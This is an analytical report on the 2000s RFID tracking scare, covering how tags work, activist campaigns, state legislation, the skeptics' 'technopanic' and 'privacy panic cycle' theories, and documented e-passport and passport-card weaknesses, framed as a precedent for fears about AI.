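# The RFID tracking scare of the 2000s as a precedent for fears about AI

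## What RFID tags are, what people feared, and what the states enacted

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) is a family of techniques for identifying goods, animals or people by radio. An RFID tag is a small chip with an antenna. When a device called a reader prompts it, the tag sends back an identifying number, or in some cases more data. Air forces used an early form in the Second World War to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. *Rights “Chipped” Away* (Ozer, 2008) describes the technology's later spread to factories and cattle herds in the 1970s. Before September 2001, few people carried a tag, and those who did mostly used it to enter buildings or pay road tolls.

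In the early 2000s, large retailers began planning to put RFID tags on their goods, and governments planned to put them in passports and licenses. Privacy groups, state legislators and some religious writers warned that companies and officials would use the tags to track people. The alarm lasted from about 2003 to 2010 and then faded. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, count it among the technology panics that came to little, and they see current fears about artificial intelligence the same way. Because others dispute that it was a panic, this report calls it "the scare."

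### How a tag and a reader work

Most of the tags discussed here are passive, meaning they have no battery. An RFID reader sends out radio energy, the tag's antenna catches enough of it to power the chip, and the chip responds by varying how the antenna absorbs or reflects the reader's signal. The reader decodes those variations into digits and passes them to a computer, which looks them up. An active tag has its own battery and can broadcast unprompted, as far as 750 feet by Ozer's figures, until the battery runs out after some years.

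A tag gives its holder no sign that a reader has prompted it, and a basic tag responds to any compatible reader, no matter who owns the reader. But a passive tag cannot determine its own location. A record of someone's movements exists only if there are readers along the route, someone logs each reading, and the logs are combined.

The distance at which all this works depends largely on how tag and reader exchange energy. In an e-passport, a passport book with a chip in it, the reader's coil and the chip's coil share a magnetic field, much as the two halves of a transformer do, and that field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. Designers of such chips aimed at about four inches. Ozer cites State Department tests, from a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that got a reading at 24 inches and put the theoretical limit above three feet. (Ozer's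 main text has "more than twenty feet" at this point. The footnote has the inches, and the footnote is the one to trust.)

Shop labels work differently, by reflecting radio waves of a much higher frequency. The California Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Bill Analysis* (2004) put their range at 25 to 30 feet. The passport card and the enhanced driver's license, two wallet-sized documents for crossing US land and sea borders, also carry long-range tags of this kind.

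What a tag stores and how far away it can be read depend on its use. Warehouse workers need to count a whole pallet as it rolls through a doorway, so a shop label needs a long range but only has to send a number identifying the product and the individual item. Border officers need to compare a traveler's face with a photograph, so an e-passport's chip stores the holder's printed details and picture, and its short range is a safeguard. The passport card is an awkward mix of the two. It sends only a serial number, which a government computer matches to a record, but it can be read from a long distance so that officers can process a line of cars quickly.

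So the document with the most data is the hardest to read from a distance, while strangers who scan the easiest one get a number that is meaningless without the database. The Smart Card Alliance, a trade group for makers of more secure chips, still objected to the passport card, telling the State Department that its long-range tag was meant for packages and was wrong for people. The group's members sold a rival product, which is a reason to discount the complaint a little, but the technical description was accurate.

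### What people feared

Organized opposition to RFID began with tags on shop goods. Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering (CASPIAN) started as a campaign against supermarket loyalty cards. *Radio-Frequency Identification*, a short history by Frith, a communication scholar at Clemson University, recounts that this campaign never gained much traction and that the group then turned to RFID. Its first success came in 2003 against the clothing company Benetton. *RFID Bill Heads to Calif. State Capitol*, in California Apparel News, reports that Benetton had announced it would tag its Sisley line and withdrew the plan after the protests.

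The next target was a "smart shelf" that Walmart tested in a Massachusetts store. By Frith's account, the shelf held tagged products and took a customer's picture when it sensed someone lifting one off. Walmart decided not to deploy the shelves. Protests against Tesco and Levi's followed in 2005 and 2006. Katherine Albrecht, CASPIAN's founder, and Liz McIntyre warned in the subtitle of their book *Spychips* (2005) that corporations and government planned to "track your every move". Frith notes that a 2006 book of warnings about RFID reached the top of Amazon's bestseller list.

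The camera shelf was real and did photograph shoppers. But item-level tagging, which puts a tag on each product, was still in trials. Walmart's much-discussed order to its 100 biggest suppliers covered pallets and cases, as eWeek's *States Look to Lock Down RFID* (2006) reported. In 2004, tags cost 20 to 50 cents each and readers about $1,000, far too much for groceries. Campaigners mostly feared what shops would do once the price fell.

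Fears about identity documents were more immediate because the government had already decided to put RFID in passports. Frith writes that a coalition of 39 groups signed an open letter against the plan in 2004. The signers included CASPIAN, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The letter did not stop the e-passport, though the State Department later redesigned it. The federal Real ID Act of 2005 then required states to redesign their driver's licenses by 2008, and privacy advocates expected every new license to contain a chip. Tim Sparapani of the ACLU told eWeek that this was "the national ID card" and that the fight would reach every state.

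In January 2005, parents in Sutter, a small town an hour north of Sacramento, wrote to the ACLU because their daughters had come home from public school with badges that seemed to contain chips. The Brittan Elementary School District had made the badges compulsory to help take attendance, and each stored a 15-digit number. Ozer, who directed technology policy at the ACLU's Northern California office and helped write the bills that followed, reports that the company, whose founders taught at the local high school, supplied the system free, gave the school a couple of thousand dollars and promised the district royalties on future sales. Ozer also reports that nobody had discussed privacy with the parents beforehand. The company ended the pilot in mid-February, but the story had already become national news.

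The most lurid fears concerned chips implanted under the skin. One such chip, the VeriChip, was about as big as a grain of rice and had federal approval for use in people. Its maker promoted it for identifying patients and controlling entry to secure areas. Marlin Schneider, a Democrat in the Wisconsin assembly, worried that employers would use implants to track their workers, and told eWeek about a proposal to implant chips in soldiers. Some evangelical Christians connected the chip with the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation, which people must have on the hand or forehead to buy or sell. Frith thinks this belief probably motivated some of the support for laws on implants, and adds that the unease was not only American or religious. In 2006 the *Daily Mail* told British readers that they might be "microchipped like dogs" within a decade.

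The more modest warnings assume little beyond how the tags work. Someone with a reader can skim a tag, that is, read it through a bag or wallet without the holder's knowledge or consent. Once somebody links the tag's number to a name, using a till receipt, a camera or just a look at the person carrying it, every later reading shows where that person is. The ACLU, the EFF and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argued in 2004 that tracking doesn't even require this link, since a unique number lets an observer follow a person from place to place and learn the name later. In August 2006, according to Ozer, the security researcher Jonathan Westhues demonstrated the risk in the California Capitol by copying a legislator's entry card onto a laptop and letting himself in through a secure door.

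The extreme warnings depend on more assumptions. Debra Bowen, a California state senator, described businesses that would scan the contents of purses and profile people as they walked through a mall. A later California bill, SB 682, contained a formal finding that chips in identity documents would allow "secret tracking of Californians on an unprecedented scale". For that to happen, someone would have to install readers nearly everywhere, then keep and combine the data they collected. The GAO's warning, which Ozer quotes, was conditional: strangers could scan people without their knowledge if readers and tags became ubiquitous. Compulsory implants for a whole population would also require a government willing to order them. Opening a door with a cloned card proves the modest claim but provides little evidence for the extreme ones.

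### The bills

At least 12 states took up RFID bills in 2005, and 17 or 18 did in 2006, depending on the count. Ozer cites a tally of more than fifty bills in 27 states by October 2006. Nearly all of them failed. In 2004, Utah's House voted 47 to 23 for a Radio Frequency Identification Right to Know Act, which would have made shops label tagged goods and let buyers disable the tags, but the state Senate let it die. A similar labeling bill in Missouri ran out of time. SecureIDNews' *Privacy bills dominate legislative activity* describes a plan for tagged windshield stickers that Texas lawmakers struck out. Roadside readers would have checked the stickers so that the state could mail $250 tickets to uninsured drivers. The idea of officials tracking cars by RFID therefore did not come only from the people who feared it.

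California's bills had the longest run and the most influence. Bowen introduced SB 1834 in February 2004. As introduced, it would have required businesses and state agencies to tell people about RFID systems, get their consent before tracking them, and remove or destroy the tags before a customer left the store. The Senate passed a much narrower version, 22 to 9. It let shops and libraries keep collecting whatever they already collected with bar codes, but prohibited them from using RFID to record what a customer picked up and put back, wore, or carried in a purse.

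The bill then drew criticism from both industry and privacy groups. Retailers and manufacturers called it premature for a technology "at its infancy". The California Grocers Association compared RFID to the internet of twenty years earlier. The privacy groups wanted far more than Bowen was now offering, including a flat ban on tracking people without consent and a halt to item-level tagging until the technology had been formally assessed. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the ACLU and the EFF as neutral in one place but lists them as opponents, alongside General Motors, in another. It lists no supporters. The bill failed in that committee on June 22, 2004, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2004).

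Another state senator, Joe Simitian, took up the effort after Sutter, and its focus shifted from shop goods to government documents. His SB 682 began as a ban on RFID in most state and local identity documents, and the Senate approved it in May 2005 by 29 to 7. An Assembly committee turned the ban into a three-year moratorium. The bill then stalled in the appropriations committee. RFID Journal's *Calif. RFID Bill Assumes New Identity* (2005) describes how the committee's chair, Judy Chu, rescued it by moving the whole text into SB 768, another Simitian bill, which until then had dealt with aquaculture.

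By the time SB 768 reached Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger in September 2006, the moratorium had also been removed. The bill still set interim security conditions for chipped documents and a penalty for skimming. Two big technology trade associations had dropped their opposition after months of negotiation, and the bill had passed the Senate 30 to 7 and the Assembly 49 to 26. Schwarzenegger vetoed it. SecureIDNews' *Governor Schwarzenegger vetoes controversial anti-RFID legislation* quotes him calling the bill "premature", because the federal government had not yet issued its standards under the Real ID Act and California's rules might contradict them. Senator Joe Simitian replied in *Governor Vetoes RFID Privacy Measure* that the public wanted legislators to solve privacy problems before they occurred.

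The governor had some reason to be patient on driver's licenses. Five months later the Department of Homeland Security proposed a printed barcode for Real ID licenses because it could identify no need to read them routinely from a distance. Ozer credits the campaigners at least partly for this proposal, and that may also be right.

Simitian came back in 2007 with five bills and a coalition that included the ACLU, labor unions and the Gun Owners of California. According to Capitol Weekly's *Technology industry and privacy advocates clash*, the industry replied that more than a billion RFID cards were in use worldwide without one case of identity theft. Two of the bills became law. One banned forced implants. The other, which made skimming a crime, had waited months in a committee that was holding back any bill likely to add to prison crowding.

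Schwarzenegger signed the bills that punished people for misusing tags, but he vetoed SB 768 and later a bill on school badges, both of which would have limited what public bodies could issue.

### What became law

Wisconsin was the first state to pass a ban. RFID Journal's *Wisconsin Governor Signs ‘Chip Implant’ Bill* (2006) reports that the law prohibits implanting a chip in anyone without consent, with fines of up to $10,000. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2415* (2007) does the same in one sentence. The California Legislature's *SB 362* (2007) is longer and more thorough. It treats any threat to withhold a job, a promotion, a benefit or medical care as compulsion, and it lets the victim sue. Oklahoma's statute, which the legal website Justia reproduces as *Forced implantation of microchip or permanent mark prohibited* (2022), also covers a "permanent mark of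 any kind". That phrase would fit the prophecy in Revelation better than it fits any product then on sale, though the statute gives no religious reason for it.

Washington and California both outlawed skimming in 2008, but to different extents. The Washington State Legislature's *Identification Documents* chapter makes it a felony to secretly read an enhanced driver's license, whatever the motive. For all other tags, the legislature's *Electronic Communication Devices* chapter punishes secret scanning only when it is done for fraud, identity theft or another illegal purpose. An earlier draft, *ESHB 1031* (2007), would have banned scanning without consent "for any purpose", but the enacted law omits that clause. California's law, in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), requires no further criminal purpose but covers only identity documents, including public library cards. Violators face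 up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,500, or both. The statutes exempt good-faith security research, so a demonstration like Westhues's would probably be legal.

| State | Year | What the law forbids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2006 | Requiring a person to have a microchip implanted | RFID Journal |
| North Dakota | 2007 | Requiring a person to have an RFID microchip implanted | North Dakota Legislative Assembly |
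| California | 2007 | Requiring, coercing or compelling a person to have an identification device implanted | California Legislature |
| Oklahoma | 2008 | Requiring a person to have a microchip or permanent mark | Justia |
| Washington | 2008 | Secretly reading an enhanced driver's license or identity card, for any purpose | Washington State Legislature |
| Washington | 2008 | Secretly scanning any RFID device for fraud, identity theft or another illegal purpose | Washington State Legislature |
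| California | 2008 | Secretly reading an identity document by RFID | Justia |
| Washington | 2009 | Reading, for commercial purposes, a tag that another organization issued | Washington State Legislature |

These laws address the fears unevenly. Half of them deal with forced implants, the most remote danger and the easiest to vote against. California's Assembly passed its ban 68 to 6. The laws do almost nothing about tags on shop goods, where the scare began. A California bill that would have made companies tell customers about the privacy features of their RFID products died in 2008 without a final Assembly vote. RFID Journal's *Washington State Adopts Second RFID Privacy Law* reports that the sponsor of a labeling bill there dropped it, saying the 2009 act gave enough protection. eWeek reported a labeling requirement in New Hampshire, but none of the laws in the table contains one.

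Washington's 2009 act allows something very close to what Bowen's failed bill would have prevented. It lets a business read any tag that it or an affiliate "issued", and it defines issuing to include placing a tag in a product or its packaging. Affiliates include suppliers, distributors and business partners. A clothing chain that sews a tag into a coat may therefore read the tag again each time the coat's owner walks into one of the chain's stores.

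No law in the table required a government to encrypt a chip or leave it out. States had no power over the design of federal passports, and SB 768, which would have set conditions for California's own documents, had failed. Even the badges that started the California campaign stayed legal. Simitian's SB 29 would have required a parent's consent before a public school could make a pupil carry one. *Governor Vetoes SB 29* (2008), a dismayed post on a consumer-advocacy blog, records the veto, which came in the same week that the skimming ban became law.

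The skimming bans are hard to enforce because a tag gives no sign that anyone has read it. Simitian contrasted this with pickpocketing, where the victim at least finds the wallet missing and can cancel the cards.

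## The case that the scare was a panic

Two weeks after Bowen's bill died in Sacramento, Jerry Brito, a law student at George Mason University, was urging readers to calm down. *Tuning out RFID panic* (Brito, 2004) addressed many shoppers' worry that a clothing store would link the tag in a sweater to the credit card used to buy it, then greet the buyer by name on the next visit. Brito thought stores wouldn't do this, because customers would find it creepy and go elsewhere. It also wouldn't work very well, because a tag identifies a sweater, which its buyer may have given away, lent out or sold on eBay. Burglars wouldn't need to scan houses for expensive televisions, because they could look through the window. Shop tags had a range of 20 to 30 feet at most, metal and liquids blocked the signal, and a long-range reader would be hard to carry or power.

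The point about the sweater is weaker than it looks. Brito's own example of familiar, tolerated tracking is Amazon, which recommends products based on past purchases. It does this even though many of those purchases are gifts, so a store can tolerate some mistakes.

Brito made one large exception. A number that a government assigns to a citizen identifies the person by design, and the citizen can't turn it down. Brito therefore worried much more about chipped identity cards than about chipped clothes, and complained that privacy activists mentioned the government "only in passing". (That was a little hard on the ACLU and the EFF, which signed the open letter against chipped passports the same year.)

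Brito's article "Relax Don't Do It" followed that fall in the *UCLA Journal of Law and Technology*. Palmer (2005) recommended it in *Exaggerated Concerns about “Privacy”* and remarked that the people protesting were mainly the kind who get upset about supermarket discount cards. CASPIAN did object to those cards.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, made the economic argument in *RFID Tags and Privacy*, whose subtitle calls the tag "a 98-Lb. Weakling". The paper argues that sellers' desire to keep their customers, blocking devices, and existing privacy law would restrain RFID better than new statutes could. It also concedes that there was "little real-world experience" on which to judge regulation. That is a fair reason to wait before regulating, but it also makes it hard to know that the tag was weak.

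The best evidence for the skeptics came from a trade publication, RFID Journal. In a long review, *Spychips Book Fails to Make Its Case* (2005), the magazine's founder, Mark Roberti, complained that Albrecht and McIntyre's book did not contain "one single concrete example" of a person whose privacy RFID had violated. Millions of people already had tags in their car keys, office passes and toll transponders, so there had been time for examples to turn up. Roberti did mention one case that came close, in which a man in a custody dispute had subpoenaed his estranged wife's toll records to prove that she worked late. The book's source did not say whether he got them.

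*Spychips* relied heavily on patent filings in which companies described ways to follow shoppers around a store, and Roberti also rightly pointed out that most patents never become products. He was less convincing about why companies would behave, because both of his examples were companies that backed down in response to objections. Amazon gave up personalized prices when customers objected, and Benetton dropped its tags when CASPIAN did. Roberti even counted CASPIAN's success as evidence that people can organize against abuses, which is odd in a review that accuses its leaders of scaring people for nothing.

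### Thierer's theory of technopanics

Adam Thierer, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, offered a general theory of episodes like this in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as "an intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. The idea comes from the British sociologist Stanley Cohen's concept of "moral panic". In the 1970s, Cohen described how editors, bishops and politicians come to treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Thierer extends the idea to fears about privacy and security, which need not involve children.

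In Thierer's account, a technopanic rests on an argument with two premises. The first is that something is frightening, and the second is that a certain action will bring it about. The conclusion is that nobody should take that action. His examples are violent video games and cyberattacks. For RFID, the argument would be that it is frightening for strangers to know where you have been, that they will know if shops tag clothes, and that shops therefore should not tag clothes. Thierer answers such arguments by asking what evidence supports the premises, what other causes might be at work, and whether something short of a ban would do. The second premise of the RFID argument is vulnerable to these questions, because it holds only if there are readers nearly everywhere and somebody pools their logs.

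An intense response to a real danger would also meet Thierer's definition. The judgment that people overreacted comes from a second concept, threat inflation, which he borrows from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall. They define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". So calling the RFID scare a panic in the dismissive sense requires a disinterested analysis of the threat, and evidence that the alarm was intense isn't enough.

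Thierer accepts that some of the concerns he discusses may be valid, but argues that education, experiment and gradual coping would still work better than regulation. His policy advice therefore doesn't depend on the fears being false, although his supporting examples mostly suggest that they were.

### "None passed"

RFID is one of those examples. In April 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on the "Internet of Things", everyday objects that connect to the internet through chips and sensors. Thierer (2013), in *Privacy and Security Implications of the Internet of Things*, urged the agency to reject the precautionary principle, which requires the makers of a technology to show that it is safe before they may use it freely. He preferred "permissionless innovation", which allows new technology by default and deals with harms as they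 appear.

One of his reasons was historical. He wrote that society initially resists new technologies, then gradually adapts to them and eventually assimilates them. His six examples were the telephone, the camera, caller ID, RFID, Gmail and location services on phones. In five sentences on RFID, he wrote that a "brief panic" followed its arrival in the early 2000s and that some people likened it to the mark of the beast. He said several states considered bills on its privacy aspects, "although none passed". He wrote that the fears were greatly exaggerated, that the panic largely passed within a few years, and that RFID now underlies much of the Internet of Things.

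The claim about the bills is false. Governors had signed every law in the table in the previous section at least four years before Thierer filed his comment. The mistake came from an outdated source. His footnote cites a column by the journalist Declan McCullagh, "Don't Regulate RFID—Yet", and dates it April 30, 2004, though McCullagh's own notice of the column, *Why not to regulate RFID* (2004), gives the date as August 30. The claim would have been right in either month, and SecureIDNews reported in 2004 that no state had yet enacted such a law. But by September 2006, according to eWeek, the governors of Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin had signed RFID laws, though Georgia's only set up a committee to study the subject.

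One might discount the implant bans because they protect bodies more than privacy, but that still leaves the skimming laws. Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1031*, which the governor signed on March 25, 2008, begins with a finding about the importance of individual privacy and warns that devices open to secret scanning "may greatly magnify the potential risk" to it.

The error damages Thierer's use of RFID as a case of adaptation. He wants to show that people get used to a technology, and develop manners and norms around it, without legislation. But some lawmakers did pass RFID laws, so the case can't show what happens without them. The laws may have had little to do with the calm that followed, but Thierer would need to argue that, and he doesn't because he thinks there were no laws.

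Thierer's policy conclusion holds up better. He told the FTC that policymakers "did not preemptively foreclose innovation" in earlier technologies, and this is roughly right for RFID, since the laws that passed mostly punish misuse rather than restrict the tags themselves. He also asks for narrow remedies to actual harms. Washington's 2008 felony law is narrow, but it came before any known harm. Ten months after the governor signed it, RFID Journal's *New York May Regulate Retail RFID Use* (2009) still reported no known identity theft or other consumer privacy breach involving tagged products.

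Thierer defines a real panic as an effort to demonize a technology and then control it. Four states banned compulsory implants, and that record comes closer to his definition than the false account of a series of failed bills.

The claim that the panic passed within a few years has a similar problem with its source. Thierer cites Brito's fall 2004 article, which came out before the Sutter badges, *Spychips* and most of the bills. Brito could argue that people were exaggerating, but it was too early to say that they had stopped. RFID Journal's *Addressing Fears About RFID* (2008) found that the debate had "changed little" more than five years after the Benetton protest, and the magazine's 2009 article counted at least 28 states that had passed or introduced RFID legislation. Thierer had suggested earlier, in *Techno Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), a post on the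 technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, that such panics now peak and die out faster. The RFID scare lasted about seven years, so it does little to support that suggestion.

### The privacy panic cycle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) had been arguing about RFID for longer than Thierer. Its president, Robert Atkinson, was fairly moderate at first. RFID Journal's *Institute Warns of Rash RFID Laws* (2004) describes a report he co-wrote while at another think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute. The report opposed premature laws but also recommended that the industry work with the federal government on detailed privacy guidelines. In May 2006 Atkinson debated Albrecht at a conference in Washington. ITIF's *RFID* (2006) records his argument that Albrecht overstated the risks and ignored benefits such as cheaper supply chains, self-service checkouts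 and less lost luggage.

ITIF's later posts were blunter. In 2009 a security consultant in California filmed himself driving around and reading the numbers off people's passport cards. ITIF's *RFID* (2009) replied that he had learned only that a card with a certain number was in a certain place at a certain time, and that anyone could learn as much by watching people in the street. It added that the concerns were "all based on scenarios not actual events". It is reasonable to argue that a serial number is of little use to a stranger, but an RFID reader that logs every card can record more people than someone watching the street.

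ITIF's *RFID* (2013) made a much worse argument. California had just backed away from putting chips in driver's licenses, and ITIF blamed "misinformation" from privacy groups. It insisted that nobody could scan such licenses in public because RFID works only within a few inches. That range is about right for a transit card, but the enhanced driver's licenses that other states already issued carry long-range tags, the same kind that the consultant in ITIF's own 2009 post had read from his car. Even Brito, who was on the same side of the argument, had acknowledged nine years earlier that shop tags could be read from much farther away.

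In September 2015 ITIF published *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, in which Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn present a general model of privacy panics. ITIF describes it as the counterpart of the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", which charts how inflated enthusiasm for new products gives way to disappointment. Castro and McQuinn trace the pattern back to the Kodak camera of 1888 and use photography, the transistor and RFID as case studies. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) sets out the cycle's four stages.

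The first stage is "Trusting Beginnings", when few people use the technology and few worry about it. RFID was at this stage while people mostly used it to open office doors and pay road tolls. The stage ends at a "Point of Panic", when "privacy fundamentalists" raise the alarm. That is the privacy researcher Alan Westin's label for the people most worried about privacy. RFID reached this point in March 2003. Philips announced on March 12 that it would ship 15 million tags for Benetton's clothes, and within days CASPIAN was calling for a boycott.

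During "Rising Panic", journalists and policymakers join in, until fear peaks at the "Height of Hysteria". RFID fits this well too, since Bowen's bill, *Spychips* and the wave of bills in other states all came within four years of the boycott.

The model fits the decline of the scare less well than its rise. In the "Deflating Fears" stage, consumers use the technology, see its benefits and relax, until they reach a "Point of Practicality". But shoppers had little chance to grow to like tags on their groceries while tags still cost too much to put there. If fears about shop goods eased in those years, familiarity is unlikely to be the reason.

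In the last stage, "Moving On", most of the public no longer fears the technology. ITIF itself complicated this account in a 2013 post by complaining that the media and policymakers still took RFID fears seriously after more than a decade. A few months earlier, Thierer had told the FTC that the panic was long over. Castro and McQuinn's model can accommodate this disagreement because it allows for "micro panics" as fear declines, but that allowance makes it difficult to say what course of events would count against the model.

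At the launch, Castro's *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015) illustrated the RFID case with a chart of the number of articles on RFID privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. A rise and fall in that number would show that journalists took up the subject and later dropped it, as the cycle predicts, but not why they dropped it. The danger may have been imaginary, companies or legislators may have dealt with it, or smartphones may have given journalists something newer to write about. Some articles on RFID privacy, such as Brito's essay and Roberti's review, also don't spread fear.

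ITIF's argument that panic does harm is separate from its curve, and stronger. Alarm can put consumers off a useful product. Seven in ten said that privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. ITIF says alarm can also delay public projects such as smart meters and electronic identification. Anyone who thinks chipped licenses were worth having would count California's retreat from them as the same kind of harm.

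### Objections to the cycle

Thierer spoke at the launch and liked the study, but in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015) he raised a serious objection, that Castro and McQuinn never say what privacy harm would be bad enough to justify alarm. He thought some harms surely would justify it, and "perhaps even a little bit of panic". He admitted that his own work had the same gap. He also thought Castro and McQuinn failed to distinguish moderate privacy groups from the few that do stoke fear, and were wrong to accuse privacy professionals of exaggerating risks for a living, since many of them work inside technology companies fixing the problems.

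Castro said at the event that policymakers should act when there is "clear privacy harm", and that privacy groups should concentrate on harms that have happened rather than ones they anticipate. This standard leaves open how much harm is enough. It is also poorly suited to harms like skimming, which leaves no trace, so policymakers could wait a long time for clear harm whether or not anyone is skimming.

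The panel at the launch agreed that government uses of technology call for more care than commercial ones, which was roughly Brito's position in 2004. One speaker, Morgan Reed of the App Association, feared that officials might use the study to excuse their own privacy violations. The panel's view is hard to reconcile with ITIF's posts on passport cards and driver's licenses, both of which governments issue.

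Henwood (2015), in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy commissioner, objected that Castro and McQuinn leave out how warnings lead companies and officials to change their designs, which makes later products safer. "Panics are not simply unfulfilled prophecies," Henwood wrote, and he compared them to the entries in a risk register, where a careful organization lists unlikely disasters along with likely ones. If he is right, a warning that people heeded and a warning that was false will look the same afterward, because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. Benetton never put the tags in its Sisley line, so we can't tell from the absence of tracked Benetton customers whether CASPIAN was wrong. Castro had granted some of this at the launch, when he said that privacy fundamentalists have an important role in identifying harm to consumers.

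*Privacy Panic Cycle*, a short post on the Canadian legal site Slaw, accepted that privacy panics are common but did not accept that this makes any particular panic baseless. It proposed comparing the risks of a new technology with those of the technology people already use. The skeptics had tried this with RFID, and the comparison sometimes supported them. A supermarket learns more about a named shopper from a loyalty card than from a tag on a soup can. But shoppers hand over the card themselves and can leave it at home.

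## Which RFID risks proved real, and why the alarm faded

Roberti's complaint that nobody could name a victim of RFID is still hard to answer. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that strangers can read or copy tags, but cases of someone using a tag to follow or rob a particular person are much harder to find. The gap between possible and actual harm varies by use. For passports, changes the government made after people complained may partly explain the gap.

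### E-passports

The State Department set out its plan for a chipped passport in a February 2005 notice, *Electronic Passport*. The chip would hold the traveler's printed details and photograph unencrypted. The department left out encryption because the passport already showed the same data in print, encrypted data would take longer to read, and encryption would need complicated coordination between countries. It thought reading the chip secretly would be very difficult, but it promised to add an unspecified "anti-skimming feature" before issuing the first chipped passports.

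Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the first reason. In comments to the department, quoted in Internet News' *Privacilla* (2005), he pointed out that a financial statement carries different risks in the mail than on a roadside billboard, even if the figures are the same. He concluded that RFID was "good for products, not people". He didn't mind tags on goods or in toll transponders, because people can refuse those, but he objected to a chip that everyone would have to carry to travel.

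In *Security and Privacy Issues in E-passports*, a technical paper from that year, Juels, Molnar and Wagner answered the other two reasons for leaving out encryption. The planned check against cloned chips already required an officer to scan the printed page, so leaving out encryption would save little time. The key could come from that same page, so countries would not need to exchange keys.

Some of the evidence against the passport was bad. Juels and his co-authors report that when the ACLU demonstrated an "e-passport" being read from three feet away, it used a warehouse tag, for which that range is ordinary.

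The department published its final rule in October, also titled *Electronic Passport* (2005). It had received 2,335 comments, and 98.5 percent were negative. Security or privacy was the main concern in 2,019 of them. Only eight raised religious objections, so fear of the mark of the beast played a very small part in this dispute. The department responded to the comments by announcing two protections.

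A layer of shielding material in the passport's front cover and spine weakens a reader's signal while the book is closed. The passport also has a digital lock called Basic Access Control. A machine at the border scans the passport number, date of birth and expiration date from the open page and computes the key from them. The chip sends a random number, and the reader has to send it back in a message encrypted with that key. If it does, the chip releases its data over an encrypted radio link, although the data stored on the chip is unencrypted.

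The shield protects a closed passport in a bag, but not one that a traveler has opened at a hotel desk, and it can't stop someone from listening in while a border officer reads the chip. Basic Access Control covers both situations, but only if the attacker can't work out the key.

The passport key was easier to guess than it should have been, because it was made of dates and a passport number, which are partly predictable. Juels and his co-authors put the strength of a US key at about 52 bits, meaning 2 to the power of 52 possibilities. Dutch passport numbers were so predictable that the figure fell to about 35 bits, which a laptop could search in a few hours. The key also never changes, so a country that has read a passport once can read it again until it expires. In 2007 the security consultant Adam Laurie read a British passport still sealed in its delivery envelope, as Albrecht recounts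 in Scientific American's *How RFID Tags Could Be Used to Track Unsuspecting People*.

The shield had gaps too. *Special alloy sleeves urged to block hackers?* (Lewan, 2009) reports that an e-passport begins to transmit some data once opened half an inch. In 2006, the security company Flexilis used this to set off an explosive in a trash can as a dummy carrying a partly open passport approached it. The State Department said it made no changes to the passport in response.

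A subtler weakness lets an attacker recognize a passport without reading its data. French e-passports gave different error messages depending on which of two checks had failed. An attacker could record a message from a genuine reading and replay it to other passports later. Only the original passport would pass the first check and fail the second, so its error message identified it. This attack worked indefinitely. *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity* (Horne and Mauw, 2020) describes a more limited attack that also works on passports without the French mistake, including those with the protocol designed to improve on Basic Access Control. It can identify someone who has just passed a checkpoint, but only while the attacker can keep the reader's session open, which in practice is a short time. The UN agency that sets the passport standard confirmed the problem but stressed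 that the traveler's personal data stayed secret. Researchers had believed that well-made passports were safe from such attacks because of a 2010 proof, but that proof depended on a bug in the proof software.

None of these demonstrations involved a real traveler whom a criminal or government had tracked, but they do show that the first design was worse than the department had admitted. The Associated Press's *Chips in official IDs raise privacy fears* (2009) describes government records that Berkeley researchers obtained. Officials had discussed the chip's security as early as January 2003 but ordered no tests until public criticism two years later. In April 2005 Frank Moss, who ran passport services, told a trade group to stop claiming a four-inch limit on the chip's range, because it "really has been proven to be wrong". The final rule, six months later, still described the chip as readable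 within about four inches.

eWeek's *Looking to Lock Down RFID* (2006) counts both protections as concessions to the protesters, but the department had already promised some kind of anti-skimming feature in February. The protesters have a stronger claim to credit for Basic Access Control, since the February plan had ruled out encryption. Germany and the Netherlands already planned to use it, which probably made it easier to concede. Neville Pattinson, who worked for a company that sold chip cards, still called the changes "a fine example of the government listening to public opinion" in Computerworld New Zealand's *US to require RFID chips in passports*.

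### Passport cards and enhanced licenses

Pattinson was much less happy with the passport card, which he said in 2007 was vulnerable to hackers and identity thieves. Neither the card nor the enhanced driver's license had any encryption.

In February 2009 Chris Paget, the consultant whose video ITIF dismissed, drove around San Francisco in a Volvo with an antenna and a Motorola reader bought on eBay for $190. According to the Associated Press, Paget took 20 minutes to pick up the serial numbers of two pedestrians' passport cards near Fisherman's Wharf, and within an hour had picked up four more from 20 feet away. Six cards in an hour is a small number for a crowded tourist district, mostly because few people had one. But Paget read them without the pedestrians taking them out, which disproved a common reassurance. Seltzer (2007), in *Uncle Sams Got an RFID Jones*, had called the tracking of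 license holders far-fetched because the trackers would need people to produce their cards.

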